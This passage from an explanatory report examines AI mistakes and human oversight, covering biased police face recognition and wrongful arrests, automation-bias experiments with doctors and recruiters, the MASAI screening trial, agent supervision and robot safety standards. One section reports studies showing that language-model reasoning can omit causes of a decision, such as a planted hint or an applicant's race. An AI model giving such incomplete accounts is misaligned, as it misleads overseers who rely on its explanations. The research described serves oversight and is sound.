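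The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem about a week before publication and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Cognitec, which makes the algorithm, replied that the police were using version 5.5 rather than the current 5.9, and that upgrades had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

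The Home Office said that trained staff check every match, and the police reissued their guidance. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, this algorithm found everyone it should have and made no false matches in any group. The government expected to introduce it in 2026, but said in November that forces could start using it in 2027.

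### Whether better algorithms close the gap

The American standards institute, NIST, has tested many companies' face recognition algorithms for years, and in 2019 it found that the one-to-many algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. This is partly because an algorithm that almost never makes a false match for anybody can have only a small gap between groups. Grother, a NIST scientist, has since shown large gains in accuracy between 2017 and 2026, and lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. The gap in the police database therefore results at least partly from using old software.

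The best algorithms still have different error rates for different demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, compares error rates by age, sex and race for one-to-one matching. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that one top-performing system from March 2025 made false matches 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe.

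That ratio compares two extreme groups, and how much it matters depends on the underlying error rates. If the software mistook one of the men for another once in 10 million comparisons, it would mistake one of the women for another about once in 28,000. This would hardly matter for unlocking a phone. But in a search of 1,000 similar faces, the chance of a false match would be about 0.01% for the men and 3.5% for the women.

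Good test results carry over to real use when the pictures, the gallery and the threshold resemble those in the test. An officer who photographs a cooperative person in the street with a phone comes close to test conditions. NPL's images were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a CCTV still may show a tilted face with a few dozen. When images are poor, two pictures of the same person score lower, which tempts users to lower the threshold. Lower thresholds increase both false matches and differences between groups. A police gallery of 19 million is about 100 times the size of NPL's. To show that the new algorithm is fair to people whom police search for on CCTV, testers would need real CCTV images, a gallery of that size and the threshold that police actually use.

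Bias is also a concern in live systems, which compare passers-by's faces with a watchlist. Essex Police paused its live cameras because of potential bias, then revised its procedures and prepared to resume using them, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles from where he was at the time. Face recognition software had wrongly matched him to the suspect, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, contrasts the arrest with the commissioners' statement, five weeks earlier, that there was no evidence of harm to any individual.

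The Home Office says two people must check a match from the police database. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews them and looks for other evidence. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Thames Valley Police said its decision to arrest Choudhury also followed a visual check by a person.

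In a letter to Choudhury, the force accepted that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But it denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. These positions are hard to reconcile, because officers who judged the images independently of the software should have had a good chance of catching the mistake, and if they followed the software, their assessment does not remove its bias. Choudhury is seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law.

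A visual check is weak even when officers do not defer to the software, because both rely on facial resemblance. The software searches millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so a wrong candidate will usually look like the suspect to a person too. Evidence of where Choudhury was that day would have been a much better test because it does not depend on his face.

According to CaraComp, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and had not always recorded their use of the software. In the year to March 2026, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure does not measure how many matches were correct.

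### How a match can contaminate a witness

Police may ask a witness to confirm the software's candidate, but the software selected that person for looking like the offender, so the witness is more likely to identify an innocent person by mistake. Suppose a witness would pick out the real thief 80% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because his car was nearby, the witness might wrongly pick him 5% of the time, which makes an identification 16 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent (80 ÷ 5). If the software found the man by searching millions of faces, the witness might wrongly pick him 50% of the time, which reduces the ratio to 1.6. The witness may be just as confident in both cases.

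A witness who is shown only the candidate's photograph may later remember the photograph instead of the offender, so an identification in court may only repeat the first mistake.

Police can reduce both problems by taking a description before the witness sees any pictures, and then showing a line-up in which everyone resembles the offender about equally. With six faces, a witness who relies on resemblance alone would pick an innocent suspect about one time in six, and an identification would be about five times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. The officer who runs the line-up should not know which person is the suspect. Even then, police need evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance.

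### Other wrongful arrests

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she has never visited. Detectives compared surveillance images with her driving licence photograph and thought the resemblance was strong enough, according to IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Error Wrongfully Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Six Months*.

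The police chief later told reporters that a neighbouring force had run fake IDs through its software and passed on Lipps's name, MPR News (2026) reported. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the other force had also submitted the surveillance pictures. A fake ID can carry a photograph of somebody other than the person using it, so even an accurate match could identify the wrong suspect.

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists two other American cases from 2025, those of Trevis Williams in New York and Beau Burgess in Orlando. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026. In one, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Both totals are probably too low, because people arrested by mistake may never learn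 that software suggested them as suspects, especially if nobody recorded the search.

### The police argument for face recognition

Police and ministers argue that the technology catches dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, fixed live face recognition cameras led to 173 arrests, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police says the system scanned almost half a million people and produced one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

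If so, the low base rate did not make the alerts unreliable. There were about 35 arrests per 100,000 faces scanned, not far above the 20 watchlist visits in the shop example, but the false match rate was about 500 times lower. One false alert in 500,000 scans also implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of false alerts was below about one in 100,000. However, the police had not released their full evaluation when Statewatch wrote, and a false alert is counted only if somebody recognises it as false.

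The benefits are harder to measure. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, but nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused without comparing the area to a similar one that had no cameras. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and police might have found some of the suspects without the cameras.

The Croydon result also provides little evidence about retrospective searches. Officers near a live camera can check someone's identity on the spot, although a mistake can still cause harm. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, says police held him for 30 minutes after a false match in London. A retrospective search uses whatever image is available from the crime, and officers may act on the result days later at the suspect's home.

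Gikay (2026), an academic who supports police use, cites more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year. Gikay argues that a ban would have kept the police from gaining the experience that good safeguards depend on. This is a reasonable argument for supervised trials, but the experience helps outsiders design safeguards only if police share it. Police knew that the algorithm they used with the national database was biased, and they kept using it for more than a year before the government published the test.

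The government's planned law would require independent tests for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. The November announcement does not say whether police would have to publish their thresholds or record how many matches are wrong.

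## Experiments on people who supervise AI decisions

Thames Valley Police had a person check the match that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest, and a remote worker answered a query from a Waymo about a school bus before the car drove past it. Neither check prevented the mistake. Cases like these do not show how often supervisors fail, because a mistake that somebody catches in time rarely makes the news. Researchers can measure the failure rate by giving people AI advice that contains known mistakes and counting how many they correct.

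### What a supervisor needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that effective oversight requires supervisors to have enough information and competence to recognise a problem, and enough authority to correct it. The supervisors' organisation also has to give them time and make clear who is responsible for what. Otherwise it may hold them responsible for harm they had no power to prevent.

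Supervisors also need to make different mistakes from the machine's. Suppose software misses 10% of tumours. If a radiologist finds 80% of the tumours that the software misses, the two together miss 2%. If the same tumours are hard for both, the radiologist might find only 30% of those the software misses, and the two together would miss 7%.

People can also make results worse by overruling correct outputs. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor changes to wrong ones. The error rate after supervision is:

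*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Supervision reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the supervisor corrects, and *w* is the share of correct outputs the supervisor spoils. For example, a supervisor who corrects half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs would reduce a 10% error rate to 6.8%, but would raise a 2% error rate to about 3%.

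Most experiments compare people who have AI advice with people who work alone, which shows whether the advice helps the person. Few also report how the AI performs by itself, which researchers need to know to tell whether the person makes the AI safer.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

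These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient was at risk. The experiment shows that even experienced specialists can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work.

In a trial published the same year, Jabbour and colleagues also measured how accurate clinicians were without AI. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, AI advice would reduce accuracy overall if more than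 about a fifth of it came from the biased model.

Newer trials use chatbots. In 2025 researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% without planted errors and 73.3% with them, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points each. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

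A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71% of the cancers that the software missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when it was running. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but it points to a danger that training people to question the software's suggestions would not address, because in these cases the software made none.

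Experience seems to protect people from automation bias in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Without AI, the least experienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with AI they did so in only seven of 30. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. With only nine readers, a few individuals could account for the difference between groups.

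The same problem may arise with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. If so, a second doctor who sees the first doctor's conclusion is also a weak check on it.

Studies differ in what they count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which would separate mistakes made under the AI's influence from those the clinician would have made anyway.

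### Biased hiring advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people correct biased hiring advice. It analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, most with little or no hiring experience, who picked applicants for 16 kinds of job. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants based on their CVs. Two applicants were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

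The researchers simulated the AI's advice and varied how strongly it favoured one group. Since participants had to choose three people, they could not pick equal numbers from both groups. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants chose more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
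| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted slightly when the AI's bias was severe, but otherwise reproduced it almost exactly. Even those who rated the AI's advice as poor changed their choices. When the advice strongly favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs, they became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White applicants. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to make people choose against stereotype about 13% more often, though the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

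A more charitable reading of these results is that participants acted reasonably. Accepting a recommendation is a sensible way to choose between four equally good applicants, and each participant saw only one severely biased set. A fair tool that picked two of the four at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time. The chance of it doing so three times in a row, for the same group each time, would be about 1 in 100. Participants never had that much evidence of bias, but an employer does if it compares outcomes across many applicants.

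*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants had done.

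Some of the professionals worked without a model, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair one.

But participants did not follow either model much. Even when the model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more money by following the advice more closely. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

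The AI had only a weak influence on the professionals' decisions, but it was enough to change the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory one. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the results of decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

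The results of the two experiments, 90% and 55%, are more compatible than they appear. In the Commission's experiment, applicants differed in age, income, education and interview scores, which gave professionals reasons to disagree with the model. In Wilson's experiment, the applicants gave participants almost no reason to disagree. How far people defer to AI depends on what other grounds they have for a decision, so no single rate of automation bias applies to every job.

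### Why a highlighted image may hide a wrong reason

Developers often try to help supervisors by highlighting the part of an image that influenced the model. One common method starts with the model's score *S*, for example its score for pneumonia, and calculates how much *S* would change if each pixel *x*ᵢ became slightly brighter or darker:

importance of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the pixel's importance is 0.2. The software then colours the most important pixels. The resulting map is often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

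The map shows which parts of the image the model's score is sensitive to, but not why. For example, a model that recognises X-rays from a portable machine might respond to the way that machine renders the lungs rather than to signs of disease. The map would still highlight the lungs, where a doctor would expect it to. The calculation also covers only tiny changes to the image, so a region that contributed heavily can appear unimportant if the score has already levelled off near its maximum. Sánchez adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

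An image explanation that highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray should make any doctor suspicious of the model's prediction. However, experiments have found little overall benefit from such explanations. Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their clinicians image explanations along with the model's predictions. When the model was biased, this group was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the group without explanations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore help a little, but they did not reverse the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model.

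*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase after adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scan again, since the neurosurgeons saw the map last.

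### Written reasoning and the work of AI agents

A language model's written explanation looks more informative than a coloured patch, but it may not mention everything that affected the answer. The model generates its reasoning one word at a time, like the rest of its output. Researchers can test for omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause.

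In hiring, the hidden influence might be an applicant's race or sex. *Thought Branches* (2025) estimates how individual sentences in a model's reasoning contribute to bias in its interview recommendations. For one CV, the sentences with the largest effects included "That's senior" and "So maybe he's overqualified". Both sound like ordinary reasons. If a model cited overqualification for 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants with the same CV, a recruiter could read every explanation carefully and find nothing wrong.

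A model's written reasoning is still useful for checking facts. For example, if it includes a claim that an applicant has no degree, a recruiter can check the CV. But the reasoning is a poor guide to any causes of the decision that the model leaves out.

AI agents are harder to check because they carry out many steps before anyone sees the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people supervising an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such an interface could make supervision worse by making people surer of wrong answers, unless they use the time saved for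 further checks.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily noticed failed checks. When defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident, either because their own tests were too general to expose it or because they misread the evidence.

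It is unclear how long people stay careful after noticing a failure. In interviews before the experiment, one person described checking less once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had reminded them to verify more.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who rarely does the task unaided may get worse at it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI before and after AI came into routine use.

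According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The main objection is that the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, once AI was available, doctors may have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas and examined lower-risk patients without it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to several months with or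 without AI and then test them all without it.

The loss would matter when the AI is unavailable or misses something the doctor is supposed to notice. If the AI is always running, patients may still be better off on balance. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

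The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial within Sweden's breast-screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI.

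The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
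| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's final round. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. With AI support, radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in their reading workload.

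The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it did not show that AI reduces them. It did rule out an increase of 20%, which was the standard the researchers had set before the trial for accepting the AI method.

With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the additional cancers would probably have appeared after the trial ended, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

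Several features of the workflow may explain why radiologists did so well. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist a place to inspect, which takes seconds and doesn't require accepting a conclusion first. The software also concentrated human effort on the riskiest images. If each reading counts equally, a 44% cut in workload means that about 12% of mammograms still had a second reader. Every mammogram had at least one human reader, who could find a cancer that the software had scored as low-risk.

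The trial tested all these features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting images by risk can itself change how readers judge them, because people are more ready to see a cancer in a pile that contains many. MASAI also had no group that relied on the software alone. The trial shows that radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, but not how many of the software's mistakes they caught.

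Good results in image-reading do not necessarily carry over to other medical work. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access failed to use much of what the model could provide, perhaps because they could not tell good advice from bad without solving the case themselves. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial used only six cases.

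People can also affect the AI's accuracy before it gives any advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and AI advice did not improve the operators' decisions about biopsies. An operator who takes a poor image may find it hard to notice that the AI has misread it.

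### Comparing the remedies

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice preserves an independent opinion. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software missed. This suggests that a record of their unaided reading would have included many cancers that they overlooked with the software running. But judging first takes as long as working without AI, and people can still abandon a correct first answer when the AI disagrees, unless they have to give a reason for changing it.

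Showing uncertainty takes less time, and a randomised trial supports the practice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors who had AI training, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

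The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. A traffic light can also miss errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the light flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A doctor would have to check 135 answers, 40 of them wrong, instead of all 1,000. But the other ten wrong answers would have a green light, which could make the doctor trust them more.

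Planting test errors in an AI's output is a way to counter the boredom of supervising a machine that is nearly always right. Airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the weapons they find. If a hospital planted 50 errors and its staff caught 40, it could estimate that they catch 80% of errors, give or take 11 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the software would have to remove them before they affected a patient's care.

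A second reader who cannot see what the AI found gives the best protection against missed alerts. Suppose the software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, such a reader would find 71 of those 100, while one who could see the software's output would find 39. But screening programmes would have to pay for another reading and settle disagreements. MASAI suggests that they can reserve the second reader for the riskiest images.

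These remedies work poorly against discrimination, because a second recruiter who sees one CV at a time is no more likely to notice it than the first. Someone else has to compare results across groups.

### When supervision adds safety

The experiments support human supervision most clearly when the person can quickly check an output against evidence that does not come from the AI. For example, a radiologist can look at the marked area of a mammogram, and a detective can find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime. Such checks are harder for a doctor who would have to redo the entire diagnosis to test a chatbot's answer, or for a driver who gets two seconds' warning.

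Supervision also works better when it concentrates on the outputs most likely to be wrong. As software improves, a person who checks everything has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake, so checking everything can eventually do harm. When a person is reliably better than the software at cases of an identifiable kind, it is safer to send those cases to that person and allow enough time to review them.

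An organisation can find out whether its supervisors help by recording the AI's answer, the person's first and final answers, and the answer that later proved correct, then using these records to calculate *c* and *w* for its own staff. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but appointing a supervisor will not make a system safer if that person introduces more errors than they correct.

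## Industrial robots: using a learned component for safety

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check this one, which lifts boxes of peppers onto pallets. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

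In early press coverage, The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited the news agency Yonhap as saying that the machine had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes. Two other early reports, The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* and The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, said the same in their headlines.

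Police disagreed. The head of investigations said the robot did not use AI and "simply picks up boxes", Kim reported in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Another officer said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. Police thought human error more likely than a defect but were still examining the machine. The Independent reported that sensor problems had already delayed the test.

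According to the police, the robot responded to a box, and nothing stopped it from moving while a man was within its reach. By their account, it was not an AI-enabled product and did not mistake the man for a box. A camera with a model trained to recognise people might have stopped the robot, but engineers would first have to show that the model rarely misses anyone.

### Other incidents

A more recent death in Japan also followed an inspection. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026) records that in June 2025 a transfer robot on a welding line trapped a temporary worker, who had leaned in to check the equipment, against a welding jig. The worker died the following January. In March 2023 a robot at a South Korean car-parts factory seriously injured someone who was examining it. Fences keep people away from robots in normal production, but people often have to go past the fences to inspect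 a machine.

Humanoid robots would work among people all the time. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful dismissal. He alleges that Figure fired him in September, days after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer that its robots could fracture a human skull. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that, according to the suit, impact tests on one model produced more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull.

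The suit also describes a malfunction in which a robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), citing CNBC, gives the depth of the gash as a quarter of an inch, but Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters. Gruendel also alleges that, after investors put in their money, Figure "gutted" a safety plan it had shown them. The company says it dismissed him for poor performance and will refute his claims in court. It had not filed a response when Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* appeared, and no ruling or settlement seems to have become public since.

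Even if the force measurements are correct, they show how badly a robot could hurt someone, not how likely an injury is. Many factory robots are strong enough to kill, and their owners manage the danger by keeping people away. A robot that folds laundry in a kitchen has to work near people, so it needs a different safeguard.

In September 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree nearly kicked an engineer in the face during a test, according to iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). A trained model, an ordinary program or a mechanical part could have caused the near miss.

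### How engineers specify a machine's safety

In a typical safety function, a sensor detects a person, a controller evaluates the signal, and a device stops the machine. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades such functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. The level depends partly on the rate of dangerous failures, which would leave the function unable to stop the machine when it should. Level d covers rates between one per million hours and one per ten million hours.

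Engineers can calculate this rate for ordinary components, such as a contactor, a heavy switch that cuts a machine's power. If 10% of contactors fail dangerously within a million operations and the failure rate is constant, there is roughly one dangerous failure per ten million operations. A contactor that operates 20 times an hour would then fail dangerously about once in 500,000 hours, which is too often for level d.

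Engineers therefore connect two contactors in series, so that either can cut the power, and check both automatically. Independent faults will rarely disable both at once, but heat or a manufacturing flaw could. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conservative assumption that 10% of failures have such a common cause. The pair would then fail about once in five million hours, which is within level d.

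Much lower failure rates are possible. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite a reference design for an emergency stop whose button and controller together have a dangerous failure rate of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in 170 million hours.

This method does not work for a model that runs exactly as its developers built it but fails to recognise someone who is kneeling. This failure is a performance limitation, and it will recur whenever someone kneels in a similar way. Duplicating the computer does not help if both copies run the same model. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype with duplicated hardware as a path towards level d. The second channel protects against a broken board, but it can detect a person the first channel missed only if its perception makes different mistakes.

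### Why testing can hardly prove the failure rate

If engineers cannot calculate how often a camera-based detector misses people, they can try to measure it. By the rule of three, they would need three million failure-free hours to show that the failure rate is below level d's upper limit, and 30 million to show that it is below the lower limit.

Staged tests can shorten the work. If people enter the danger zone ten times an hour in normal use, one dangerous failure per million hours corresponds to one missed person per ten million entries. Showing that takes 30 million entries without a miss. A test rig with one entry every 30 seconds would need 28 years, and 100 rigs would need about three and a half months, which is expensive but not impossible. It is harder to make the test entries as varied as real ones, with different people, clothes, postures, lighting and obstructions.

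Counting video frames makes the task look much easier than it is. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30 million in less than 12 days. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so if the detector misses a person in one, it will probably miss them in the next.

Statisticians estimate how much information such a sample contains from *m*, the number of frames in each group, and ρ, the correlation between frames in the same group:

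effective number of trials = total frames ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If each person is visible for ten seconds, *m* is 300. With a correlation of 0.9, those 300 frames are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent trials, and 30 million frames to about 111,000. A perfect record would then show that the miss rate is below about one in 37,000, rather than the one in ten million it would show if every frame were independent.

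Wrongly assuming that a detector's errors are independent can make them look harmless. Suppose the detector misses people in 1% of frames, and the robot fails to stop only if the detector misses someone in three frames in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen once in a million sets of three frames. But if all the misses involved one worker in 100, whose overalls match the wall, the robot would never stop for that worker.

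Developers have to allow for this when they divide their data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft, kept all the images of any one runway in the same set. Its 1,458 validation images came from only five runways, so they give little evidence of how the software would perform on a runway that looked very different.

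### How far away a person must be

A detector must also be fast enough. The distance at which a robot has to start reacting depends on how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it moves towards them at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 seconds to react, then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.2 metres:

person's movement: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

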